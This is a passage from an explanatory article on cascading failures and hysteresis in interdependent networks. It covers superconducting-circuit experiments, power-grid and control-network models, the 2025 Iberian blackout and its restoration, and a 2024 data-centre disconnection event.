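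A shortfall could simply mean there were too few crews. To separate this from recovery coupling, Danziger and Barabási studied Tropical Storm Imelda, which flooded the area around Houston, Texas, in September 2019. A shortage of crews should slow repairs everywhere in a company's area, while blocked roads should slow them mainly nearby. More than 95% of the outages over 30 km from flooded roads ended within 10 hours, but 40% of those within 5 km of a flooded road lasted longer. Far from the floods, repairs were about as fast as in normal conditions. In the storm area, they were slower than during the previous 60 days.

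Near flooded roads, repairs per hour fell as the number of outages rose, which also supports the same explanation. If crews had been the only limit, the rate should have leveled off once every crew was busy.

The comparison makes a general shortage of crews an unlikely explanation, but it does not fully isolate the effect of the flooded roads. Places near those roads were probably flooded more severely, so the electrical damage there may have been harder to repair regardless of the roads. Distance from a flooded road is also only a rough measure of access. Danziger and Barabási found that flooded roads caused only minor delays in downtown Houston but severe ones in Beaumont and northeast Houston.

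### When neither network can repair the other

The Houston data show dependence in one direction, from roads to power, but it can also run both ways. After Hurricane Sandy struck the United States in 2012, an earlier study counted at least 85 cases in which restoring one system depended on another. Some flooded roads had drainage pumps that needed electricity, and power crews needed those roads.

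Danziger and Barabási model this mutual dependence with two identical networks. In the general form, a site's repair rate is the normal rate multiplied by

1 − α(1 − y),

where y is the working share of the support network around the site, and α measures how much repairs depend on it. At α = 0, support makes no difference. At α = 1, repairs stop completely when there is none.

For the calculation of the whole system, they replace the local average y with the probability that a link leads to the largest connected component of the support network. (They define this term as the probability that it does not, but their collapsed solution requires the opposite.) In an Erdős–Rényi network, this probability equals P, the size of the giant component in the single-network equation. Let w be the undamaged share of each network and R the normal repair rate divided by the damage rate. With α = 1, damage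 and repair balance when

w = RP(1 − w).

The left side is proportional to new damage, which affects only undamaged nodes. The right side is proportional to repairs, which need both a damaged node and working support. If w is below 1/k, the network has no giant component, so P is zero and repairs stop. Damage then continues until w is also zero. This collapsed state is stable no matter how fast crews normally work, because neither network can provide what the other needs for repairs. Danziger and Barabási call it a "catch 22" phase.

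The table shows an illustrative calculation for k = 4. The last column gives the undamaged share below which a coupled pair collapses.

| Normal repair rate ÷ damage rate (R) | Undamaged share without coupling | Undamaged share with coupling | Coupled pair collapses from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 95% | 95% | 26% |
| 9 | 90% | 89% | 27% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 31% |
| 2 | 67% | 0% | – |

When repairs are fast, coupling barely affects everyday operation. At R = 19, it lowers the undamaged share by less than half a percentage point. However, the coupled networks would never recover from a disaster that left less than 26% of both undamaged, whereas an uncoupled network would recover from any disaster. If R falls to about 2.5, the coupled pair no longer has a working state, and the undamaged share drops abruptly from 46% to zero.

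This result depends on requiring support to come through the largest component. If a site's repair rate instead depends on the average state of the support nodes around it, as in Danziger and Barabási's simulations, the balance in a large, well-mixed network becomes approximately w = Rw(1 − w). When R is greater than 1, any small working remnant then grows back, so only a pair of networks with no working nodes stays down. The largest-component rule is reasonable if repair crews need an unbroken route from a distant depot, but the averaging rule fits better if they can use whatever works nearby.

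The collapsed state is also sensitive to α. If a fraction 1 − α of the normal repair rate needs no outside support, repairs continue at that slower pace even after a total collapse. If R(1 − α) is greater than 1/(k − 1), these repairs eventually rebuild a giant component and normal repair resumes. For k = 4, this takes less than 2% of the normal repair rate at R = 19 and about 8% at R = 4. Crews with their own fuel, radios and off-road vehicles could restore both networks, although the first stage would be very slow.

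The outage records support only part of this theory. They show that repairs slow down after large disruptions, and the Houston comparison makes damaged support networks a likely cause. Simulations also reproduced the shape of the observed slowdown better with α = 1 than with lower values. But Danziger and Barabási report no real pair of networks that stayed down because each needed the other for repairs. The stable collapsed state and the resulting prediction of hysteresis come only from the model.

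## Laboratory tests in superconductors and other materials

Physicists at Bar-Ilan University in Israel have tested small electrical circuits for hysteresis by deliberately bringing them down and back up, which nobody can do with a national power grid. *Interdependent Superconducting Networks* (Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Physics* in 2023) described the first such experiment. It used a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance when it is cold enough.

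### How heat acts as a dependency link

Above a critical temperature, a superconductor enters the normal state and becomes an ordinary resistive metal. The circuits are square grids of narrow strips, and irregularities in the material give each segment a slightly different critical temperature. A grid has practically no resistance if an unbroken path of superconducting segments crosses it, so the segments act as connectivity links.

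A normal segment gives off heat when current flows through it, like the wire in a toaster. The heat lowers the current that nearby segments can carry without resistance. In the model of Bonamassa and colleagues, a segment at temperature T has the limit

I(T) = I₀(1 − T/T_c)²,

where T_c is its critical temperature and I₀ is its limit at absolute zero. With the average values for one of their layers, 58 microamperes (µA) and 2.9 kelvin (K), the limit is 5.6 µA at 2.0 K and 4.4 µA at 2.1 K. Warming the segment by a tenth of a degree thus costs it a fifth of its capacity. A hot segment in one grid can push a segment in the other past its limit, and that segment then heats the first grid. Heat is the dependency link.

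In these experiments, raising the refrigerator's temperature acts as damage to the network, and lowering it acts as repair. Network models have to assume a rule for when failed parts restart, but here the rule follows from the material's physics. A segment becomes superconducting again as soon as its own temperature and current allow it.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows when heat produces a jump. Suppose the share of normal segments rises evenly from 0% at 2.0 K to 100% at 2.5 K, and a fully normal circuit warms itself by h.

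- If h is 0.2 K, the last segments fail when the refrigerator is at 2.3 K, because the circuit is 0.2 K warmer. The transition is narrower than it would be without self-heating, but it is still gradual and follows the same path in both directions.
- If h is 0.7 K, the first failures at 2.0 K start a runaway. Each small rise in the circuit's temperature causes enough failures to warm it by a further 1.4 times that rise, so every segment fails. The circuit then starts to recover only when its own temperature falls to 2.5 K, which requires a refrigerator at 1.8 K. The hysteresis loop is 0.2 K wide.

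The abrupt jump and the hysteresis loop appear together once h exceeds the width of the gradual transition. Raising h from 0.2 to 0.7 K takes less than twice the current, because heat grows with the square of the current.

### Two layers of indium oxide

Bonamassa and colleagues made each grid from a film of indium oxide 50 nanometres thick, with 31 strips in each direction. The strips were 720 micrometres long, so the device was less than a millimetre across. They separated the two grids with 100 to 150 nanometres of aluminium oxide, which blocks current but conducts heat. The second grid lay exactly above the first, and they confirmed by testing that no current leaked between them.

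The researchers could switch the coupling on and off. When they measured each layer separately, its resistance rose gradually with temperature and fell along the same curve on cooling. Larger currents made the curve steeper, but the resistance never jumped in the range they tested. When they sent the same current through both layers at once, the layers' resistances jumped together only when the current was above about 15 µA. These jumps happened at different temperatures on heating and cooling.

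At 24 µA, the layer with the lower critical temperature became partly resistive below 1.7 K, before the joint jump on heating. On cooling, superconductivity returned abruptly at about 1.8 K. A simulation matched to the samples produced jumps at 2.08 K on heating and 1.88 K on cooling, a hysteresis loop 0.20 K wide. The simulated cooling threshold was within about 0.1 K of the measured one.

On heating, the weaker layer turned resistive first and warmed the other, so it determined when the pair failed. On cooling, the stronger layer became superconducting first and stopped heating its partner, so it determined when the pair recovered. Majdandzic and colleagues' repair strategy relies on a similar effect, in which restarting one network makes the other easier to restart.

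Bonamassa and colleagues also solved a simplified version of their model, in which each layer responds to the total heat of the other. This version predicts that at high enough currents there is no recovery threshold. A pair of layers that starts out superconducting can stay that way, but a pair that has become normal would produce enough heat to remain normal even in a refrigerator at absolute zero. Only reducing the current would restore superconductivity.

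### The cascade behind the jump

A joint jump could in principle happen without a long chain of failures. Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024) looked for such a chain in *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*, which appeared in 2025 as *The random cascading origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*. They held the temperature fixed and varied the current in samples of different sizes. The largest had 416 segments along each side, or about 173,000 in each layer.

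Small samples changed state gradually and at the same current in both directions. Large samples jumped, and they left the superconducting state at a higher current than the one at which they returned to it. In percolation theory, a small network only blurs the jump. In the experiment, a small sample also produces less heat, which weakens the coupling. The comparison therefore supports the idea that the jump and hysteresis appear together as coupling grows, but it does not separate the effects of size and heat.

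To follow the transition over time, Gross and colleagues started with both layers in the normal state and suddenly lowered the current to just below the threshold. The resistance then stayed almost constant, in some runs for thousands of seconds, before dropping to zero. Zhou and colleagues had found the same plateau in simulations of interdependent networks, and its length followed the same two scaling laws in the experiment. It doubled when the distance to the threshold shrank to a quarter, and it grew as the cube root of the number of segments.

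The branching factor also behaved as the theory predicts. Gross and colleagues estimated it by dividing each change in resistance by the previous change. The average was below one at currents where the normal state survived, above one where it collapsed, and equal to one at the threshold. The evidence is indirect because they measured the resistance of a whole layer and did not observe individual segments triggering one another.

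The scaling laws also don't explain how many seconds the plateau lasts. The cube root of 173,000 is about 56. If the cascade has on the order of a hundred steps, each step of a thousand-second plateau takes about ten seconds. Yet Gross and colleagues put the time for heat to pass between the layers at a millionth of a second or less.

These plateaus occurred during recovery, as the layers went from normal to superconducting, which is perhaps more important for the comparison with infrastructure. Gross and colleagues expect an analogous cascade in the other direction but did not measure it. The two directions may differ in detail, because in earlier simulations by Bonamassa and colleagues the plateau lengthened more steeply near the threshold on heating (with an exponent of about 0.65) than on cooling (0.5).

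### A single layer can do the same

A single layer of indium oxide can jump without a second network if the current is large enough. Sallem, Yadid and colleagues (2025) showed this in *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* by using larger currents than the first experiment, in which an isolated layer never jumped. Their layer also showed hysteresis and a plateau before the jump. One layer needs more current than two because it has fewer segments to produce heat.

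Researchers tested the role of heat by comparing two grids of the same design, made side by side, one on glass and the other on silicon, which conducts heat about 50,000 times better at 2 K. Glass traps heat near the grid, while silicon lets it escape.

| Current | Grid on glass | Grid on silicon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 µA | Gradual | Gradual |
| 100 µA | Abrupt, with hysteresis | Gradual |
| 170 µA | Abrupt, with hysteresis | Abrupt, with hysteresis |

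The two grids differed as expected if heat causes the hysteresis. When heated, they left the superconducting state at similar temperatures, because a superconducting grid produces almost no heat for the glass to trap. When cooled from the normal state, the grid on glass recovered at a lower temperature than the other grid. The material underneath therefore changed the recovery threshold much more than the collapse threshold, as the share of sources does in Min and Goh's model.

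Sallem and colleagues also used a sensitive magnetic detector to map the current inside a grid of niobium, another superconductor. At 0.1 milliamperes, the current followed a complicated set of paths during a gradual transition. At 1 milliampere, the map changed abruptly from one simple pattern to another.

They conclude that the jump depends on a second kind of interaction and its range, not on a second network. Parshani and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in theory, using dependency links within one network. The first experiment is still a clean comparison between coupled and uncoupled layers, but it found no jumps in single layers because of the currents it used.

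#### Vanadium dioxide

Gotesdyner, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *Interdependent-Network Criticality without a Second Network*, found similar behaviour in vanadium dioxide, which is not a superconductor. It is an insulator at room temperature and becomes metallic at around 340 K (67 °C), where its resistance falls by a factor of about 10,000. The researchers cut a thin film into a grid of wires and applied a fixed voltage. When a segment becomes metallic under these conditions, it draws more current and gives off more heat, which makes other segments switch. This feedback depends on the power supply as well as the material, because the same change would reduce the heat if the current were fixed instead.

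At 0.5 volts, the resistance fell gradually as the grid warmed, but above about 5.5 volts it dropped abruptly. Close to the threshold, the drop came after a long plateau. At 10 volts, lowering the temperature by 0.02 K extended the plateau from about 3,000 seconds to more than 13,000. The resistance fell in many small steps during the plateau, as groups of segments switched.

Gotesdyner and colleagues propose using these steps as a warning. They estimated whether the rate of switching was rising or falling, and scaled the result so that a value of one corresponds to a branching factor of one. In three runs that ended in a sudden drop, the value rose above one and stayed there, in one case from about 7,150 seconds before the drop. Three runs without a drop showed no such lasting rise. Six runs is a small sample, and the estimated crossing time shifted by 16 to 42% depending on the analysis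 settings. The rule also counts a crossing only if the value stays above one until the end of the record, which an operator could not know in advance.

The hysteresis in this material is little evidence of interdependence, because an uncut film of vanadium dioxide already has a loop about 10 K wide and the published analysis covers only heating. A simpler model may also explain the jump. Gotesdyner and colleagues modeled the whole film as having one temperature and heating itself. They fitted the model to the curves at 0.5 and 7 volts, and it predicted the temperature of the drop well at three other voltages.

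#### How specific is the evidence?

All three systems match the exponents of interdependent networks wherever researchers have measured them:

| Measured behaviour | Theory | Two indium oxide layers | One indium oxide layer | Vanadium dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to the jump, as a power of the distance to the threshold | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | About 1/2 |
| Growth of the plateau, as an inverse power of that distance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | About 1/2 |
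| Growth of the plateau, as a power of the number of segments | 1/3 | 1/3 | Not reported | Not yet tested |

The first two exponents are weaker evidence than they look, because neither requires a network. A square root appears whenever a stable state vanishes at a tangency, and so does a delay that grows with the inverse square root of the distance from that point. Gotesdyner and colleagues acknowledge that other driven systems with delayed switching have the same delay law, but they argue for a random cascade because their plateau lasts far longer than the device takes to warm up and because they can see the separate steps. Their uniform-temperature model gave an exponent of 0.57 to 0.6 for the approach to the jump over a comparable range, which is close to the measured value.

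The cube root in the last row is more specific because it comes from random fluctuations in a branching process that uses up a finite system. The two-layer experiment therefore provides the best evidence so far for the cascade itself.

### When heat spreads near or far

In theory, the length of the dependency links determines whether a lattice collapses gradually, from a growing hole, or all at once. In *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026) tested this by simulating indium oxide with a model calibrated to the experiments. They varied r, the distance in segments that heat spreads, on grids with 100 segments per side.

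As it cooled, a single layer showed all three kinds of transition. When r was very short, the layer became superconducting gradually. At intermediate r, small superconducting patches formed and grew until they crossed the grid. When heat spread across the whole layer, there was a plateau and then a joint jump, and the resistance followed the square-root law of a mixed-order transition.

In these simulations, dependence spread recovery as well as failure. A segment that becomes superconducting stops giving off heat, so the segments around it cool, which helps them recover too. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, dependency links transmit only failure. Because of this difference, an intermediate range made recovery easiest in the cooling simulations, whereas it made collapse easiest in Li and colleagues' lattices. The cooling transition occurred at 1.74 K for r of about 1.7, compared with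 1.70 K when heat spread everywhere.

The current also added a mechanism that the lattice models lack. When a segment turns normal, its current moves to its neighbours and can overload them. A superconducting patch therefore grew first across the direction of the current, one column at a time, and then along it.

#### Long-range coupling that protects

Yadid and colleagues found that a two-layer circuit, when warmed, stayed superconducting up to a higher temperature if the heat spread further. In the lattice models, by contrast, a pair of lattices collapses sooner when partner nodes can be anywhere than when they are directly above each other.

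The difference arises because a long dependency link in the lattice models is as strong as a short one, whereas a normal segment gives off a limited amount of heat. Spreading that heat ten times as far in each direction leaves about a hundredth as much at any one place. Heat that stays close also reaches the neighbours that have just taken over the segment's current, so the heat and the extra current act on them together.

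The effect was modest, and part of it fell within the statistical error under other definitions of the threshold. Yadid and colleagues present it as proof that such protection is possible, not as a general rule, and no experiment has yet tested it. The demonstration used a conversion of heat into temperature 25,000 times weaker than in the single-layer simulations.

A further simulation produced hysteresis without a jump. When heat stayed close to its source, the resistance changed gradually in both directions but at different temperatures. Unlike a superconducting segment, a normal one heats itself, which delays its return to the superconducting state. Choi, Min and Goh found a similar gap without a jump in their coupled lattices, but it came from the way large clusters form. In the superconductor, the state of an individual segment can depend on its history, so a hysteresis loop in the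 total resistance is not enough to show a collective effect.

### From materials to infrastructure

The experiments show that the mechanism occurs in physical systems. Researchers took systems that change gradually and reversibly and strengthened a second interaction between their parts. The systems then jumped together, with separate thresholds for collapse and recovery. When the researchers weakened that interaction by lowering the current or letting heat escape, the gradual transition returned. All of these studies come from Bar-Ilan groups that include Shlomo Havlin, a co-author of the original theory, so work from an independent laboratory would strengthen the evidence.

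The laboratory tests cannot show that a power grid and its control network have the same feedback. In the circuits, heat reaches many segments at once, every segment follows the same physical law, and an experimenter can raise the current until the coupling is strong enough to cause an abrupt collapse. Infrastructure has backup supplies, local control and operators who intervene, and its builders determine how strong its dependencies are. Bar-Ilan University describes the device as "a physical analogy" to the networks in the Italian blackout. Determining whether real grids have strong enough dependencies to collapse in this way requires outage records and engineering models.

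## What power grids and their control networks show

Buldyrev and colleagues motivated their model with the blackout of 28 September 2003, which affected about 56 million people in Italy and around Geneva. In their account, failures passed back and forth between two networks, as power station shutdowns disabled communication nodes and the loss of those nodes shut down more power stations.

Overloaded lines and lost imports can explain the collapse more simply, without any contribution from the communication network. At about 3 a.m., a 400-kilovolt line carrying hydroelectric power from Switzerland to Italy discharged into a tree and disconnected automatically. Its power moved to parallel lines and overloaded them. A second Swiss line failed about 25 minutes later, and within seconds the remaining lines into Italy disconnected too. Italy had been importing a large share of its electricity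 that night. Without the imports, its grid's frequency fell, and the grid collapsed within about three minutes.

Danziger and Barabási also reject the usual reading of the blackout, that communication failures triggered a cascade in the power grid. They trace this reading to Buldyrev and colleagues and to a 2008 paper by Rosato and colleagues. Citing a 2005 paper by Bologna and Setola, they write that the failures prolonged the recovery by making it harder for operators to talk to each other, but did not trigger a cascade. Communication equipment needed power from the grid to keep running, but the grid needed communication mainly to restart. The cascade in the model requires that neither network can keep running without the other, so the blackout is a poor example of it, although the mathematics still holds.

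### How failures travel through a power grid

Percolation models also simplify what happens inside the grid. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014; final version 2017) starts from the premise that when a line goes out of service, its power spreads over all the parallel routes, as the laws of circuits require. Failures therefore do not spread from neighbour to neighbour, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away.

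Korkali and colleagues compared two models of cascades on five networks: a model of the Polish power grid, a square lattice, an Erdős–Rényi network, a random network with equal degrees and a scale-free network. Each had 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. In the contagion model, a node fails when the share of its neighbours that have failed exceeds a limit drawn at random for that node. The power-flow model recalculates the flow on every line after each failure and removes the overloaded lines. If the grid splits, the model adjusts supply and demand within each piece until they match. It repeats these steps until no line is overloaded.

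The two models ranked the networks almost identically. The Polish grid and the lattice were the most fragile, and the scale-free network was the sturdiest. But the grid and the lattice were much more fragile in the power-flow model than in the contagion model, so a study that ignored power flows would have overestimated how much damage they could survive.

The transition in the power-flow model was also more gradual. However, Korkali and colleagues measured the probability that more than half of the nodes stay connected, which can decline slowly as the initial failure grows even if every run either loses little or collapses. The gradual transition therefore does not show that individual blackouts are gradual.

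### When a control network helps

Korkali and colleagues then coupled the Polish grid to a communication network. They made this network by copying the grid, because power lines and data cables often follow similar routes, and then randomly rewiring 10% of the links. A share q of the grid's nodes was connected to the communication network. In the main comparison, 5% of the nodes failed at the start.

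In three of the four versions tested, a control centre uses the communication network to receive measurements from every node it can reach. When a line is overloaded, the centre calculates which generators or customers to cut back and sends the commands before the line fails. The versions differ in what happens when equipment loses power or control.

| Version | What a failure does | Effect of more coupling |
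|---|---|---|
| Coupled topological model | Breaks in either network remove matching links in the other, and there is no control centre | Less robust |
| Ideal smart grid | Communication nodes have reliable batteries and keep working through a power failure | More robust |
| Non-ideal smart grid | A communication node fails with a probability equal to the share of local demand that has lost power | More robust |
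| Vulnerable smart grid | Generators and customers at a node go down at once when its communication node fails | Less robust |

The non-ideal smart grid is the most informative case, because power failures can still damage its communication network. If half of the demand at a node loses power, its communication node has a 50% chance of failing. Other nodes may then lose their route to the control centre, which leaves them without protection against overloads. Coupling still made the system more robust, and full coupling made it the most robust. Korkali and colleagues also compared full coupling with none in all five types of network, and found that full coupling was more robust in each.

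The topological model includes the communication network's failures but not its role in controlling the grid, so connecting the two can only do harm. The comparison with the smart grids shows that much of the usual pessimism about coupling comes from leaving out this role.

#### Does losing control shut down a power station?

Percolation theorists can fairly reply that coupling is harmful in the vulnerable smart grid, even though the physics of power flow and the useful work of the control centre are the same as in the other two smart grids. The difference is the rule that a node fails when it loses control, which is the dependency link of Buldyrev and colleagues. Whether coupling helps or harms therefore depends on whether power equipment can run without instructions, which engineers can determine for each piece of equipment.

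Korkali and colleagues consider the vulnerable case unrealistic, because design standards aim to prevent power failures from causing communication failures, and vice versa. Most modern control systems also have battery backup, which makes a fully dependent grid unlikely, though some equipment may still shut down if its control system fails.

The Polish grid has an average of 2.42 links per node. Two Erdős–Rényi networks with that average would collapse abruptly only if more than about 41% of their nodes depended on a partner, according to an illustrative calculation with the equation of Bashan and colleagues. On coupled lattices with distant partners, however, any share above zero makes the collapse abrupt, and the Polish grid behaved more like a lattice than like a random network in both models of Korkali and colleagues. Neither threshold can serve as a safety limit for a real grid.

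The original model does not fit a working grid with this average. Two fully dependent Erdős–Rényi networks need an average of at least 2.4554 links per node to have a mutual giant component, so a pair averaging 2.42 would have none even before any node failed. Real grids have more even degrees than Erdős–Rényi networks, and the communication network in this study shares most of its links with the grid. Both features make a pair more robust.

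The favourable result for coupling depends on the control centre receiving correct measurements, choosing the right response and delivering it in time. Korkali and colleagues note that automation can introduce new kinds of failure, such as cyberattacks that reach more components, but the smart-grid versions omit these failures. Their power-flow model is also linearised, a standard simplification that leaves out changes in voltage.

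### Sharing load between grids

Power grids also connect to each other. These links carry electricity, so a failure on one side does not automatically disable the node on the other. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) examines how many such links a grid should have to avoid large cascades.

In the sandpile model, grains of sand represent load. Grains fall on random nodes, and each node can hold as many grains as it has links. A node with more than that topples and passes one grain along each link, which may make its neighbours topple too. A small share of the grains disappears on the way, so the load does not build up indefinitely. Most cascades are small, but a few cover almost the whole network.

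In simulations of two random networks with three internal links per node, Brummitt and colleagues gave each node a link to the other network with probability p. Raising p from 0.0005 to 0.075 reduced the chance that a cascade would cover more than half of one network by 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the excess load. Adding still more links raised the chance again, because cascades spread more easily from the other network and the extra links increased the total load the system could hold, which fed larger cascades.

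With the number of links that is best for one grid, small cascades are more frequent than in an isolated grid, and the largest cascades across both grids together become larger. If one grid starts cascades more often than the other, no single number of links is best for both. Brummitt and colleagues point to the North American blackout of August 2003, which spread from a grid in Ohio to Michigan and then to Ontario and New York.

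They also studied the wiring of two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them. Their calculations, which assume that the branches of a cascade never meet, agreed well with simulations on these grids. The calculations and the simulations both used sandpile rules, so their agreement does not test whether electricity follows those rules.

Korkali and colleagues found that coupling worked best either at zero or at its maximum, whereas Brummitt and colleagues found an optimum in between. The results are compatible because the two studies modelled different kinds of link. Brummitt and colleagues linked two grids, and such a link can relieve an overload or cause one, depending on where the load is. Korkali and colleagues linked a grid to a control centre, and in the smart-grid models the centre's instructions always help if they arrive.

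The sandpile model gives no information about hysteresis, because a node that topples stays in service and can immediately take on load again. The network therefore never enters a collapsed state from which it would have to restart.

### How Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025

About 55 million people lost power on 28 April 2025 in the largest European blackout since the Italian one, according to Bialek (2026). The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first European blackout to begin with voltage that was too high.

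Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without delivering energy. Lightly loaded lines produce it, and a surplus raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors absorb the surplus. On that day, Spain could not absorb enough of it quickly enough.

Half an hour before the collapse, power began to oscillate, first in Iberia from 12:03 and then between distant parts of Europe from 12:19. Operators reduced exports to France and switched more lines into service, 11 of them in Spain according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). The oscillations died down, but each line now carried less power, so the voltage rose, though it was still within the permitted range.

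Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in the grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 megawatts of solar generation |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar generation disconnect in several regions |
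| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The cascade sustained itself through a feedback between voltage and disconnections. Spanish rules had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, whatever the voltage. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protection systems disconnected other plants. Nineteen seconds passed between the first two large losses, but only about one second between the next two.

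The grid also had little margin between the voltages it permitted and those at which generators could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts in some conditions, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some disconnected at lower voltages because their protection settings were wrong. Operators had connected about 58% of the available shunt reactor capacity by 12:32, according to ENTSO-E. They switched the reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest.

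The emergency plans automatically cut off customers, as designed, but could not stop the cascade. Their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency of the grid. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) attributes the first failures to voltage and the later ones to falling frequency. Inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines, slows changes in frequency, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step "even with significantly higher inertia values".

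ENTSO-E's simplified diagram of causes shows no telecommunications failure. The collapse took place within the power system, as in Italy. It resembled the collapse in single-layer superconductors in that each failure changed a shared physical quantity and pushed other parts past their limits. That quantity was heat in the superconducting circuits and voltage in Spain. The collapse in Spain and Portugal is therefore a real case of abrupt collapse through a second interaction in one network. It cannot test the theory's exponents, because that would take many comparable cascades.

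The blackout also exposes a weakness in the case for coupling, because the model of Korkali and colleagues cannot produce a voltage cascade and its control centre responds before equipment fails. In Spain, the last stage was too fast for manual control, and earlier commands that solved one problem had made another worse. Better control might still have prevented the blackout. The panel's simulations showed that more reactive power in reserve could have stopped the cascade, and the panel recommends switching shunt reactors automatically. The benefit of a control network depends on what it can measure, which equipment it can command and how quickly it can act.

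### Restarting the two countries

A large power station usually needs electricity from outside to start its pumps, fans and control systems. A few plants can start without it, which engineers call a black start. These plants, and lines from a neighbouring grid that still works, are the closest equivalent to the sources in Min and Goh's model.

In *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, Gouverneur (2025) explains that Spain began restoring its grid with power from France and Morocco and then added black-start plants. Portugal began with two black-start plants and later received help through Spain.

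The first high-voltage line from France was live at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, according to SEP, the association of Polish electrical engineers. By then Portugal's grid operator had already asked both of its black-start plants to begin, but they did not succeed until 16:11 and 17:26, according to the timeline in *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*.

Black-start plants can supply a small area around them, called an island, which operators later join to others. Power Peak Digest reports that eight islands were running in Spain by 15:30. Other attempts failed, so operators restarted Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas from neighbouring zones. At 18:36, a line from Spain reconnected Portugal to the European grid. Operators had fully restored Portugal's transmission grid by 00:22 and Spain's by about 04:00. By 07:00, Spain had restored 99.95% of demand, according to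 its grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

Neighbouring grids could help restore Spain's supply only because they had kept running. Automatic disconnection at the French border cut off Spain's exports and imports, but it also kept the collapse from spreading and left a strong supply on the French side. If France had lost power too, Spain would have had to rely far more on plants that proved hard to start.

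#### What happened to communications

Mobile networks in Portugal lost mains electricity at once and switched to batteries or generators. These supplies ran down while people used their phones more, according to *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, an analysis by the mobile industry's association, GSMA. Service returned as the grid was restarted from north to south, so disruption lasted later into the night in Lisbon than in Porto.

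Restoring the grid also depended on communications. Voice links failed at local distribution companies and power stations, though the national transmission operators' links kept working. The expert panel lists these failures among the problems that slowed the restart, along with black-start plants that did not start, islands that were hard to keep stable, and a lack of information about small solar installations. It does not say how many hours each problem added.

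This is a clearer example of the pattern that Danziger and Barabási describe for Italy. Communications depended on electricity, though batteries delayed the effect of losing it. The loss of communications did not help bring down the grid, but it slowed the repair. Neither country reached the point where each network needed the other to be restored first, because the transmission operators had working communications of their own.

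The panel recommends at least 24 hours of voice and data links that work through a blackout and do not depend on public networks. Spain needed about 15 and a half hours to restore its transmission grid, so 24 hours would have been enough. In a longer blackout, the batteries could run out before crews finished, which would slow the rest of the recovery.

### Hysteresis or slow repair?

The grid collapsed within 90 seconds and took more than 15 hours to restore. That difference alone is not evidence of hysteresis, because repairs can be slow even if the collapse and recovery thresholds are the same.

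The better evidence is that the grid could not restart by itself. At 12:34, Spain and Portugal still had most of the power stations and lines that had supplied them two minutes earlier. Protection systems had disconnected this equipment, and operators spent the following hours largely starting and reconnecting it. Without black-start plants or electricity from abroad, the grid would have stayed without power. Much the same equipment could thus be part of a working grid or a blacked-out one, depending on what had just happened, which is close to bistability.

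There is also some evidence that a restarting grid needs better conditions than a running one. The panel warns that reconnecting lines with a lot of solar power too early can bring down a small island of restored grid. A complete grid can absorb the same solar power because it has far more generators and customers to balance it.

The blackout shows a collapsed state that persists without outside help, followed by slow repair. It does not establish hysteresis in the defined sense, which would require a collapse threshold and a recovery threshold for the same condition. The collapse depended on voltage and reactive power, whereas the restart depended on black-start plants, foreign supply, communications and stable islands. Nobody varied one of these in both directions while holding the others fixed, as physicists did with temperature in the superconducting circuits.

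Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, called the recovery "quite rapid" in the ECO News article *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. The panel still wants operators to test black starts under realistic conditions every three years. Plants that can start without power from the grid contribute little while the grid is running, so a fault in them may go unnoticed until a blackout.

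### Data centres that disconnect together

Communication and computing equipment can also affect the grid through its electricity use, without controlling the grid. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States led data centres using about 1,500 megawatts to disconnect at almost the same time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability in the United States and Canada, later reviewed the incident.

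The data centres had disconnected themselves from the grid. Automatic switches tried several times to reconnect the faulty line, and each attempt caused another brief voltage dip. Data centres protect their computers from such dips by switching to batteries and generators. Some of their systems also count the dips and, after three within a minute, keep the site on its own supply until staff reconnect it.

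A sudden loss of demand raises a grid's frequency, because there is too much generation, and its voltage, because the lines are lightly loaded. Both rose in this case, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. The grid stayed up and the computers kept running on backup power, so no cascade followed. The lost demand was about 60% of the 2.5 gigawatts of generation that Spain lost before its collapse, though losing generation lowers frequency instead of raising it.

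The incident shows that computing can affect the grid in turn, through protection that makes sense for each site alone. For a cascade to pass back and forth, the rise in voltage would have to disconnect generators or cause new disturbances that disconnected more data centres. That did not happen in July 2024. Manual reconnection still creates a small form of hysteresis at each site, because at normal grid voltage a data centre may be connected or disconnected, depending on whether its protection has recently counted three dips.

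## Online services that stay down after the cause is gone

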